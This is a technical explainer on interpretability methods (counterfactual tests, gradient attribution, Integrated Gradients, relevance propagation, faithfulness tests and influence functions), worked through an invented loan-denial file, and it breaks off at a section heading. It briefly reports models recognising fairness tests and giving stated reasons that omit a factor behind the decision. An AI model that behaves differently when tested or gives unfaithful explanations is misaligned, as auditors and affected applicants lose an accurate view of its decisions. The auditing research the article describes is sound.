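# Gradient tracing, probing and causal mediation as tools for explaining language-model decisions

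## What it means to explain a language model's decision

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. It can answer "Approve" or "Deny" when given a loan application and asked for a verdict. Organisations are testing such models for scoring job applications, recommending credit and drafting medical triage assessments (Vohra and Ravikiran, *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, 2026). Nobody writes rules for how the network weighs income against debt. Training adjusts its billions of internal numbers automatically, so explaining a decision means working out afterwards what in the application, or in the network, produced it.

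Researchers use three families of methods to explain a language model's decisions. Gradient methods measure how strongly the output responds to small changes. Probes measure what information the network's internal states contain. Causal mediation replaces some of these states and measures how the output changes. The three families address different questions, and much confusion comes from treating an answer to one question as an answer to another.

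### A loan file inside a transformer

Suppose a lender gives a model this invented file:

> Applicant: Denise Carter. Income: $58,000. Loan requested: $210,000. Debt-to-income ratio: 41%. Missed payments in two years: 1. Postcode: 4170. Decision (Approve or Deny):

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. Every layer then adds its output to the vector at each token position, and this running sum is called the residual stream.

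A layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes a weight for its own position and every earlier one, takes a weighted sum of transformed vectors from those positions, and adds the result to the stream at its own position. A head at the final colon might in this way fetch what the stream holds about the debt ratio. The MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron) then works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes the results through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original size. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe heads as mainly routing and combining information and MLP blocks as often transforming it and retrieving facts. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the stream after layer *l* is

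*h*(*l*) = *h*(*l* − 1) + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP block

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix that has one column for each token in its vocabulary. This gives every possible next token a raw score, its logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Say that "Approve" gets a logit of 11.8 and "Deny" gets 12.2. The decision score is the difference:

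*m* = logit(Approve) − logit(Deny) = 11.8 − 12.2 = −0.4

A negative score means denial. The decision is close, with "Approve" getting about 40% of the probability that falls on these two answers and "Deny" about 60%.

One reason to use the difference between two logits instead of a single logit is that anything that raises both equally, such as a prompt that invites a one-word answer, cancels out. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) give another in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*: a single token's score mixes overlapping influences such as grammar and meaning, so some methods explain why the model predicted one token instead of a named alternative.

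The difference *m* is also a sum with one term per component, such as a head or an MLP block, if the rescaling is held fixed. This is because every component adds its output to the same stream and the last step is a matrix multiplication. In the Carter file, the heads might contribute −0.9 in total, the MLP blocks +0.4 and the original token vector +0.1. Each term measures only a component's direct effect on the output, so a head in layer 5 that passes the debt ratio to an MLP block in layer 20 can have a term near zero and still matter a great deal.

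### Changing the file and watching the score

The simplest way to find out why the model denied Carter the loan is to change one field in the file, run the model again and compare the results. Suppose most residents of postcode 4170 are Black, most residents of 4290 are white, and the two districts have similar incomes. The original file, with postcode 4170, and a copy with postcode 4290 form a counterfactual pair, two inputs that differ only in the factor under study. If the copy scores +0.7, the change has raised *m* by 0.7 − (−0.4) = 1.1 and turned a denial into an approval. This 1.1 is the total effect of the change on this file, whatever route it took through the network.

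*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed explanations of this type to help people understand an automated decision, contest it, or get a different one in future. The method is easy to apply at scale. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 8,373 real mortgage applications from majority-Black, majority-Hispanic and Asian-concentrated neighbourhoods. The researchers kept every fact about the applicant but replaced the neighbourhood's relative income and minority share with those of a majority-white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area, matched closely on income. Three of the four models, all small open ones, denied the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often. The gap was widest for Llama-3.1-8B on Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where it denied 54.7% of the original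 applications and 34.0% of the altered ones. The researchers had switched off random sampling and changed nothing about the applicants, so the neighbourhood fields must have caused the gap.

That is strong evidence, and collecting it takes only black-box access, which is the ability to send inputs and read outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this as the minimum access an auditor should have, because the results show how the actual system behaves.

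Changing an input can test only the factors that a person or a model has proposed. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose the factors, and found some that a hand-written list might well miss. For example, two models from Google's Gemma family approved loans 3 to 4 percentage points more often when the application had a formal tone. An altered file can also be unrealistic. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) notes that in credit data, flipping an applicant's race while keeping the postcode fixed can produce a person who hardly exists in the real population. A model's response to that file may tell us little about real applicants.

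Models can also recognise a fairness test. Vohra and Ravikiran gave five larger, more recent models hiring, lending and triage files that were identical except for the name. When four copies of one file appeared side by side under names suggesting different races, the models ranked them equal every time. When shown the request again and asked its purpose, they identified it as a fairness test 89% of the time in their own words and every time when given a list of options. Ties in such an obvious test are almost no evidence of how the models treat real applicants. The researchers therefore also used single-file ratings, yes-or-no decisions and disguised rankings, and none of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for multiple testing. This need not conflict with the mortgage results, because the models were different and a name is probably a weaker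 cue than a stated minority percentage.

Even a clean result does not show how an input affected the decision. Postcode 4170 might lower the score because the model associates it with race, house prices or defaults, and a lender would want to know which. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that black-box tests alone cannot separate these pathways. Barez and colleagues add that two models can give identical outputs on a test while computing them differently, one by a robust rule and the other by a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs.

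*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that white-box access, meaning access to a model's weights, activations and gradients, lets auditors run stronger attacks on the model and interpret it more thoroughly. But internal analysis takes computing power and researchers' time, and it often recovers only part of the computation. It therefore makes sense for an auditor to start with the input test and use internal analysis for the questions that test leaves unanswered.

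### Sensitivity, information and use

A modest claim about race and the Carter denial is that the decision is *sensitive* to the postcode, meaning that *m* changes when the postcode changes. Swapping the postcode tests this with one large step, while gradient methods use an infinitely small one, calculating how fast *m* changes as the numbers that represent each token change.

Another claim is that the model *holds information* about the racial makeup of the district, although the file never mentions it. This claim is about activations, the vectors that parts of the network compute on a given input. To test it, a researcher collects activations from many files, labels each file by type of district, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the activations. If the probe succeeds on new files, the district's racial makeup is decodable.

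In a discrimination case, the most important claim is that the model *uses* this information to decide. Supporting that claim requires changing the information inside the network and checking whether the score changes too. Causal mediation does this, for example, by running the original file with one activation replaced by its value from the 4290 run.

Any of these claims can be true while another is false. A model that has learned from a large part of the web may hold plenty of information about a postcode that no later layer uses when it scores a loan. Barez and colleagues describe such information as "leftover" from earlier processing, and they say that probing alone cannot show that "the model uses" a property. Conversely, the score may respond to the postcode only through house prices. A gradient near zero also does not show that a field had no influence. An applicant with nine missed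 payments may already have the lowest possible score, so slightly more or fewer missed payments would not change it, even though they are the reason for the denial. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, recommends a direct check. If a method identifies "France" as the reason a model answered "Paris", one can change "France" to "Italy" and see whether the answer becomes "Rome".

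In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims of this kind using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder. Its rungs, from lowest to highest, are associations, the effects of interventions, and what would have happened in a particular case. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. A probe result is on the lowest rung. Replacing an activation provides evidence on the middle rung, but it shows only that this internal state can change the output, since other routes through the model may have the same effect. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, the researchers judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the method behind them allowed. Part of the problem is ambiguous words such as "encodes", which can mean that a probe found something or that the model relies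 on it.

### One applicant or all of them

A local explanation concerns a single case, while a global explanation describes how the system decides in general. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) illustrates local explanation with the question "Why did my loan get rejected?" Carter wants a local explanation, and a banking regulator mostly needs a global one.

It is hard to infer an individual effect from an average one, or the reverse. The New York gap in the mortgage study is a net figure over many files, so it does not identify which applicants were refused a loan because of the neighbourhood. Some files fail with either neighbourhood and some pass with either. An average can also hide effects entirely. If a postcode raises *m* by 1 in half the files and lowers it by 1 in the rest, the average effect is zero. Carter's result, on the other hand, might have occurred only because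 that file was close to the decision threshold. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) examines only whether stand-ins for a protected trait changed one specific hiring decision.

Internal methods divide in the same way. Researchers often describe a mechanism as a circuit, a subnetwork of components and the connections between them. Barez and colleagues distinguish circuits that reproduce a behaviour across a dataset from circuits traced for a single query. A circuit traced for the Carter file may not be the one that produces the decision on the next applicant's file.

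### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose the model's output also includes an explanation that the loan was denied because a debt-to-income ratio of 41% is too high. Changing the postcode reversed the verdict while the ratio stayed at 41%, so this reason is at best incomplete, even though most loan officers would accept it. Arcuschin and colleagues found in several models that written reasons can leave out a factor that changed the decision.

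*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) supplies the standard distinction between plausible explanations, which convince people, and faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. In its hypothetical example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

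An explanation can also be useful without showing what the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with it because they could trust the answer whenever the highlights looked sensible, even though the highlights would be unrelated to what the model relied on. They therefore rule out human ratings as a measure of faithfulness, since people who could judge it would already understand the model. One alternative is to delete the words that an explanation ranks highest and see whether the decision changes.

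They also expect no method to be faithful everywhere, and propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. This is a sensible standard for an audit, but it is hard to apply because researchers cannot observe the decision process directly. They rely on indirect tests, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that these rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

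### Three procedures called gradient tracing

A gradient records how fast one quantity changes as each of many others changes. Networks learn by means of gradients, and the same calculation, running backwards from the output, can serve to explain a decision. But "gradient tracing" can refer to three different procedures, which Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, set side by side:

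- **Back to the input.** Differentiate *m* with respect to the vector of each token. This gives an input attribution, a score for each word or field of the file.
- **Back to training examples.** Take the model's loss, its error on a text, and differentiate it with respect to the weights, once for a training example and once for the Carter file with its answer. Multiply the two gradients entry by entry and add up the products. A large positive total means that a small training step on that example would make the same answer more likely.
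- **Back to components.** Differentiate *m* with respect to the activation of a head or MLP block, then multiply by the difference between that activation in two runs. The result, known as attribution patching, estimates what replacing the activation would do, without replacing it.

The outputs describe different things. A high score for the postcode token is about this file, a high score for an old newspaper article about the district is about how the model came to respond as it does, and a high score for a head in layer 12 is about the path from the file to the verdict. A developer who reports only that they traced the gradients of a decision has not specified whether they traced them to the input, the training data or the model's components.

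The procedures all require little compute. A single backward pass produces a gradient for every token in a 60-token file, while deleting the tokens one at a time takes 60 extra runs of the model.

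## Gradients traced to the words of the input

A backward pass gives a gradient for every token in the Carter file. Each gradient is a vector of the same length as the token's embedding, which is the vector that represents the token at the model's input. Each entry in the gradient is the rate at which the decision score *m* would change if the matching number in the embedding rose slightly. To obtain an input attribution, researchers have to reduce the gradient to one number per token. Several methods do this, and they can give conflicting results for the same file.

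### From a gradient to a score

Suppose embeddings had only two entries, the token for Carter's one missed payment had the embedding (0.5, −1.0), and the gradient of *m* at this token was (0.2, 0.4). The plain gradient method, which many papers call saliency, measures the size of the gradient. Summing the absolute values of its entries gives 0.6. This score is never negative, so it shows that *m* is sensitive to the token but not whether the token counts for or against the applicant.

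Gradient times input multiplies the embedding and the gradient entry by entry and adds the products, which gives 0.5 × 0.2 − 1.0 × 0.4 = −0.3 here. The minus sign means that the token lowers *m*. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) relates this number to the effect of setting the input to zero. By this estimate, *m* would rise by 0.3 if zeros replaced the token's embedding. The estimate assumes that the slope stays constant as the embedding goes to zero, which is rarely true of a neural network.

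The results of both methods also depend on which output one differentiates, and the difference *m* is again a better choice than a single logit. Suppose the phrase "Decision (Approve or Deny):" scores +3.0 for "Approve" and +3.1 for "Deny", while the debt ratio scores −0.2 and +0.4. The phrase matters most if we look only at "Approve". For *m*, the phrase scores −0.1 and the debt ratio −0.6, which is much closer to what Carter wants to know.

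Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, adapted three existing methods in this way. For saliency, they subtract one logit from the other before measuring the size of the gradient, because sizes have no sign and would not cancel. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) applies the same subtraction to a different type of token score in GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM models. The choice of the second answer also matters, because if the model could reply "Refer", the reasons for "Approve" over "Refer" might differ from the reasons for it over "Deny".

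### Integrated Gradients and the baseline

As the applicant with nine missed payments showed, a decisive field can have a gradient near zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed a method for such cases, Integrated Gradients. It starts from a second input, the baseline *x′*, moves in a straight line to the actual input *x*, and collects the gradient along the way:

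IG*ᵢ* = (*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*m*/∂*xᵢ* at the point *x′* + *a*(*x* − *x′*) d*a*

Here *i* stands for one entry of one embedding, and *a* runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The integral is the average slope along the line, which the formula multiplies by the distance travelled. A token's score is the sum of the results for all entries of its embedding. A computer approximates the integral by averaging the slope at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5% of the exact value, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000.

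The exact scores always add up to *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x′*), a property called completeness. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because summing the rate of change along a path gives the total change. If the approximated scores do not add up to this difference, the calculation needs more points, but each point requires another pass through the model. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) used only 16 points and still needed 6.45 seconds per film review on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 0.63 seconds for saliency.

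The baseline determines what the scores measure. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an embedding of all zeros. They acknowledge that this is not a valid text, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero naturally represents a word with no importance. This argument is probably weaker for current language models, because many of them rescale each vector to a standard size before the first layer uses it.

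For a decision about a person, another person's file is often a better baseline. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, suggest asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" If the baseline is the copy of Carter's file with postcode 4290, which scored +0.7, the tokens' scores must add up to −0.4 − 0.7 = −1.1. All the other tokens are the same in both files, so *xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ* is zero for them and the postcode receives the entire −1.1. Swapping the postcode had already shown this with one extra run.

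Integrated Gradients becomes more informative when the files differ in several fields. Suppose a successful applicant has an income of $90,000, a debt ratio of 25%, no missed payments, postcode 4290 and a score of +3.1. Carter's score is 3.5 lower, and the method might divide this difference into −1.0 for income, −1.4 for the debt ratio, −0.6 for the missed payment and −0.5 for the postcode. If the baseline applicant had three missed payments, Carter's single one could get a positive attribution score instead. Neither result is wrong, but readers need to know the baseline to interpret an attribution score.

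The remaining practical problems are that the files have to line up token by token and that the points between them are mixtures of embeddings that correspond to no actual word or number. When no single reference is obviously right, Shrikumar and colleagues average the results over several. For DNA sequences, they created the references by shuffling each original many times. An auditor could similarly average over many approved applications.

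### From tokens to fields

A tokenizer may split "$58,000" into four pieces, none of which means "income" on its own. Because Integrated Gradients scores add up to a known total, an analyst can sum the scores of the pieces. If they are 0.00, −0.30, +0.05 and −0.15, the income field scores −0.40. Sundararajan and colleagues summed scores in the same way for a chemistry model, where bonded pairs of atoms accounted for 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs for −3%.

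Saliency scores are unsuited to summing over a field's tokens because they are never negative, so a field with many tokens tends to get a large total simply because it is long. Signed scores can cancel when summed, so a field with scores of +0.9 and −1.0 gets a total of only −0.1. It is also unclear whether the label "Postcode:" belongs to the postcode or to the form. The analyst should settle such questions before seeing the scores, and should report the tokens' scores separately when they largely cancel. If the model writes out its reasoning before the verdict, the words of that reasoning also receive scores, and part of the file's influence on the verdict passes through those words.

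### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also works backwards from the output, but it replaces the ordinary gradient with special rules for each type of layer. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) gives its central principle as conservation, which means that the total relevance stays the same from one layer to the next. The basic rule divides a neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If two inputs contributed +4 and −1 to a neuron with a relevance of 1.5, they receive +2.0 and −0.5.

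For transformers, LRP needs additional rules for normalisation layers and for products, such as attention weights multiplied by the vectors that a head moves. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) implements these rules as gradient times input with a modified gradient. This takes a single backward pass, so LRP can require little more compute than saliency.

LRP's results depend heavily on its rules. *Not Just a Black Box* shows that in a network made of piecewise linear parts, basic LRP is the same as gradient times input, so it has the same blind spot wherever the output is flat. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two small networks that give identical outputs for every input and showed that LRP assigns them different scores. That may be acceptable to someone who wants to know how the network computes its answer, but it is awkward in an explanation of which facts about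 the applicant mattered.

### Two proofs of income

Suppose an applicant submits a payslip and a bank statement, and either one is enough to prove the income. Let *x₁* be 1 if the file contains the payslip and 0 if it does not, and let *x₂* do the same for the bank statement. The decision score is

*m* = 2 min(*x₁* + *x₂*, 1)

With both documents, *x₁* + *x₂* is 2, the minimum is 1 and *m* is 2. Three ways of measuring the importance of the payslip give these results:

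- The gradient is 0. A slight change in *x₁* leaves the sum above 1, so *m* stays at 2.
- Integrated Gradients from the baseline (0, 0) gives 1. Along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the sum is 2*a*. The slope with respect to *x₁* is 2 until *a* reaches one half and 0 after that, so its average is 1.
- Removing the payslip changes *m* by 0, because the bank statement is still there.

The three numbers are the same for the bank statement. Removing both documents lowers *m* by 2, the total that Integrated Gradients divides between them.

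All three answers are correct. The gradient shows that a slightly weaker payslip would make no difference. Removal shows that the applicant could have left the payslip out. Integrated Gradients shows the payslip's share of the gap between this file and one without any proof of income, when that gap is divided equally between the two documents. An applicant who asks "Did I need to send this?" should get the answer from removal. A lender who concluded from the zeros for the gradient and removal that the model ignores proof of income would be seriously mistaken.

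The example is adapted from Shrikumar and colleagues, who present it as a failure of both gradients and removal to capture an input's importance. Their method, DeepLIFT, compares every neuron's activation with its value on a reference input, so it gives credit even where the slope is zero. Calling this a failure is fair if one wants to divide up credit, but too harsh if one wants to know what would happen without the payslip.

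Even dividing credit among inputs has no single correct result. If a score equals the lower of two property valuations, 1 and 3, and the baseline is 0 for both, Integrated Gradients assigns the entire score of 1 to the lower valuation. Shapley values, which the SHAP method estimates, assign one half to each valuation, because they add the inputs one at a time and average each input's effect over all possible orders. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example in abstract form, say that preferring one result over the other seems "somewhat subjective".

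Overlapping evidence causes another problem when a lender retrains its model. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) discuss a credit model that uses income and debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated in lending data. Retraining the model on the same data with a different random seed can reverse the order in which SHAP ranks the two. They report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Their work mostly concerns models of tabular data. A ranking can still be right about the particular model that made a decision, but a lender should not present it as a fact about lending.

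A field can also have a high score without predicting default. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reviews evidence that gradients, LRP, Integrated Gradients and SHAP all assign importance to "suppressor" variables, which have no statistical association with the target. Local living costs, for instance, might be unrelated to default but still help a model adjust income for purchasing power. The score for living costs would then correctly describe the model, but it would be misleading if read as evidence that borrowers' living costs are related to default.

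### What the impossibility theorem proves

For a large class of feature attribution methods, a negative score for income does not generally justify the inference that a slightly higher income would have helped, though Carter may well draw it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*.

Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output for the actual input minus the output for the baseline, or minus the average output if there are many baselines. When a model's output is a sum of separate functions, one for income, one for the debt ratio and so on, a linear method gives income the same score as it would if the income function were the whole model.

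Integrated Gradients and SHAP both produce attributions that sum to the whole gap between the model's output and its baseline output. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, both also give income an attribution that doesn't depend on the other inputs. For Integrated Gradients, the first property follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, and the second holds because the slope for income depends only on income. For SHAP, the first holds because the effects of adding the inputs one by one always sum to the whole gap, and the second holds because adding income has the same effect in every order.

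The theorem concerns someone who sees only a feature's attribution for one applicant and must decide which of two behaviours the model shows within a range around the feature's current value, such as "the output rises with income" or "the output falls with income". Any decision rule has a success rate that it can guarantee for every model of the rising type and another that it can guarantee for every model of the falling type. The theorem states that these two rates cannot add up to more than 1. No rule can therefore guarantee a higher total than a coin flip, which is right half the time for each type.

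An example with one feature shows why. The feature's baseline is 0 and the applicant's value is 1. In model A, the output rises in a straight line from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the applicant's value and keeps rising. In model B, the output rises from 0 to 1.2 when the feature reaches 0.8, then falls steadily, passing through 1 at the applicant's value. Every complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both models, because the output differs from the baseline output by 1 in both. Yet a small increase in the feature helps the applicant under model A and hurts them under model B. The full proof similarly keeps the model's behaviour near the applicant fixed and changes the function elsewhere until the attribution takes any desired value.

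The proof needs a baseline outside the range in question and a family of models flexible enough to bend in this way, as neural networks of reasonable size are. Bilodeau and colleagues show that even in a much simpler family of curves, the sign of a complete and linear attribution gives the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time. They also trained small neural networks, none of them language models, on five tabular datasets, including one about credit approval, and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the tests. The plain gradient and some other local methods did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no better than chance on images.

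The theorem shows that the score alone cannot guarantee an answer about nearby inputs, not that every attribution is wrong. A particular trained model might be regular enough for the scores to be informative, though someone would have to demonstrate that. The theorem also does not affect the claim that the scores add up to the gap from the baseline. It does not cover the plain gradient, because the plain gradient is not complete. For small enough changes, the gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature. An analyst can still use attributions to choose which fields to test.

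Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define concretely what they want to find out and then query the model directly. They calculate that a general search for sensitivity to small changes, with ten features and a model whose output changes no faster than its input, would take about 20,000 evaluations to catch over 90% of sensitive cases without false alarms. A specific question takes far fewer. If Carter wants to know whether an income of $63,000 would have been enough, the lender can change the figure and run the file once.

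### Testing the scores by removing words

Researchers also query the model to test whether an attribution is faithful. A deletion test removes the tokens with the highest scores and checks whether the output changes a lot. A retention test keeps only those tokens and checks whether the output stays much the same. Many papers say that the first test measures comprehensiveness and the second measures sufficiency.

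Both tests can mislead. After a deletion test has removed most of a loan file, the remaining fragments are unlike anything in the model's training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues chose their method based on mathematical requirements partly because they could not separate such side effects from errors in the attribution. If an attribution ranks the payslip first but the file repeats its information elsewhere, deleting the payslip has no effect, even though its score may be a fair share of the credit. Tests can also favor methods that resemble them. Value Zeroing scores a token by zeroing its representation and measuring the change, so it is well suited to a test that does something similar.

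Huang and Chan identified a further problem in two "soft" versions of these tests, Soft-NS for retention and Soft-NC for deletion. Both treat a token's score as a probability. Soft-NS keeps each token with that probability and zeroes its embedding otherwise, while Soft-NC removes tokens with that probability. A method that gives every token a high score therefore keeps more text in the retention test and gets a better result. On film reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average and had a retention result of 0.132, better than every established method in the comparison. Integrated Gradients, for example, kept 18 words and had a result of 0.089.

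Huang and Chan's correction, π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC, makes all methods keep or remove the same expected share of the text, π. It raises the scores to whatever power makes their average equal π. Squaring scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, for example, gives 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, which lowers the average from 0.50 to about 0.36 without changing the ranking. They repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and summarise the results as the area under the curve.

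They used the new tests to compare eight methods and random scores on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with two sentiment datasets, the BoolQ yes-or-no questions, and two text-generation tasks. One of the methods, their own Grad-ELLM, measures how the next token's logit responds to each attention layer's output. It combines this with what each input token contributes to that layer and how closely the token matches the layer's query.

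Grad-ELLM had the best average in the deletion test on both models, 0.919 on one and 0.520 on the other, compared with 0.779 and 0.499 for random scores. Without BoolQ, the 0.919 average drops to about 0.55 over the other four datasets, slightly below plain attention weights at 0.57. The comparison also favored Grad-ELLM because Huang and Chan chose its number of layers separately for each model and dataset according to its results on these same measures, while most of the other methods ran with default settings. No method was consistently best in the retention test.

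The comparison with random scores is more important for an audit. Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept or removed more than about half of the text. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and gradient times input had lower averages than random scores in the deletion test, but did better than random in the retention test. An explanation that highlights three decisive words in a file depends on the very top of the ranking being right, and these results give little support for that.

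### The way words are removed

The way a test removes words is an arbitrary choice, as is the amount of text. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, examined whether this choice changes the verdict on an attribution. They kept the 20% of tokens with the highest scores and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other examples. They repeated this with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. The win rate is the percentage of random sets that the attribution beats at preserving the model's prediction, so 50% is chance.

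The study covered seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English tasks: short film reviews (SST-2), long film reviews (IMDb), news topics (AG News), and deciding whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI). It tested attention weights and gradient scores, but left out Integrated Gradients for the models with 7 billion parameters or more because of the memory it needs. Some of the win rates for attention weights were:

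| Model and task | Other words deleted | Other words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, e-SNLI | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, e-SNLI | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, IMDb | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | 60.6% | 52.4% |
| Mistral-7B, AG News | 51.7% | 42.7% |

In the first row, the same scores for the same model look clearly faithful in one test and worse than random in the other. Basu and Chakraborty count a win rate of at least 55% as positive evidence, and changing the removal method moved 5 of the 28 attention results across that threshold. Deletion usually gave higher win rates than replacement on short texts and lower ones on long reviews, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long review damages it more than replacing the words does.

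In the word-deletion test, 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and method did worse than random, and 14 of these involved gradient scores. In several short reviews, the gradient ranked the word "a" highest and missed adjectives such as "gorgeous". But gradient scores also had the highest win rate in the English tests, 97.2%, for Llama-3.1-8B on e-SNLI. These mixed results make a general claim about whether gradients work for language models hard to defend, so an auditor has to test the method on the model and task at hand.

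The study also supports Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human ratings as a measure of faithfulness. On e-SNLI, Basu and Chakraborty measured how much the highest-scoring words overlapped with the words people marked as reasons. This overlap had almost no correlation with the win rate in any of three models. They recommend reporting results for at least two ways of removing words, with a random comparison for each, and treating disagreement between them as real uncertainty.

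To better define an absent word, *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) averages the response's probability over every token that could stand in the position, weighting each by the probability the model assigns it there. The token's score is the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability with the actual token to this average. This avoids gaps in the text, but it compares a postcode with an average over plausible postcodes rather than with one particular alternative.

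*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to fill in masked tokens. In that training, a mask means "no information at this position", so an auditor can blank out a field without giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input. For the many models not trained on such masks, it is usually better to replace a field with a realistic value from another application than to delete it.

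## Gradients traced to training examples

Changing the postcode in the Carter file shows that the model responds to it, but not where the model learned to do so. Any link it makes between postcode 4170 and race, house prices or defaults must come from training. One way to find the source is to search the training data for text that matches the output word for word. As Barez and colleagues point out, this works for memorised passages but explains little when a model combines many sources. It is useless for a one-word answer like "Deny". Gradient methods instead estimate how much each training text contributed to the answer, whether or not the wording matches.

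### Leaving one text out

The influence of a text *z* is usually defined counterfactually, as the difference in loss between a model trained on all *n* texts and one trained on all of them except *z*. The loss is measured on a query *q*, such as the Carter file with the answer "Deny", and equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives that answer. If the loss is higher without *z*, then *z* supported the denial. Measuring the influence of every text this way takes *n* extra training runs, and even a modest pretraining corpus contains hundreds of millions of texts.

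Influence functions, a tool from statistics, estimate the result without retraining. Give *z* a small extra weight ε in the training loss, so that ε = −1/*n* removes it. At the end of ideal training, the gradient of the total loss is zero, because no small change to the model's weights improves it. The extra emphasis on *z* upsets this balance, and the weights shift until the gradient is zero again. The size of the shift depends on how sharply the training loss curves, which the Hessian *H*, the matrix of its second derivatives, records:

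shift in weights per unit of ε = −*H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Multiplying this by the query's gradient gives the change in the query's loss. Setting ε to −1/*n* cancels the minus sign:

change in *L*(*q*) when *z* is removed ≈ (1/*n*) × ∇*L*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

The influence score is the part after 1/*n*. The training gradient gives the direction in which *z* pushes the weights, and the query gradient gives the directions that affect the answer. The inverse Hessian shrinks the push in directions where the rest of the data tightly constrains the weights and enlarges it where the constraint is weak.

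Suppose a model has a single weight *w*, and its loss on a value *v* is ½(*w* − *v*)². Ten training values average 3, so training sets *w* to 3. One of the ten is 6, and the query is 5. Their gradients are 3 − 6 = −3 and 3 − 5 = −2, and the curvature is 1, so the influence score is (−3)(−2)/1 = 6. Removing that training example should therefore raise the query's loss by about 6/10 = 0.60. Retraining without it moves *w* to 24/9, or about 2.67, and raises the loss from 2.00 to 2.72. The actual increase is 0.72, so the estimate has the right sign but is somewhat too small.

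As with input attributions, an analyst can trace the decision score *m* instead of a single answer. Because *m* equals the loss on "Deny" minus the loss on "Approve", its gradient can replace the query gradient. A positive score then means that removing a training text would raise *m*, so the text had pushed the model towards denial.

The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum and that the Hessian has an inverse, but neither usually holds for a large network. The standard fix is to replace the Hessian with a related matrix that has no negative eigenvalues and add a small constant to its diagonal. Barez and colleagues explain that the resulting score estimates how the finished model would respond to more weight on *z* if its parameters and other predictions had to stay close to their present values. This is useful to know, but weaker than the claim that the model would have approved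 the loan without this text.

Leave-one-out influence can also miss the effect of redundant examples, and better mathematics cannot fix this. If ten newspapers printed the same report about Carter's district, removing one would probably change nothing, even if the ten together mattered a great deal. This is the same redundancy as in the payslip and bank statement example, now in the training data.

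### Following the training run

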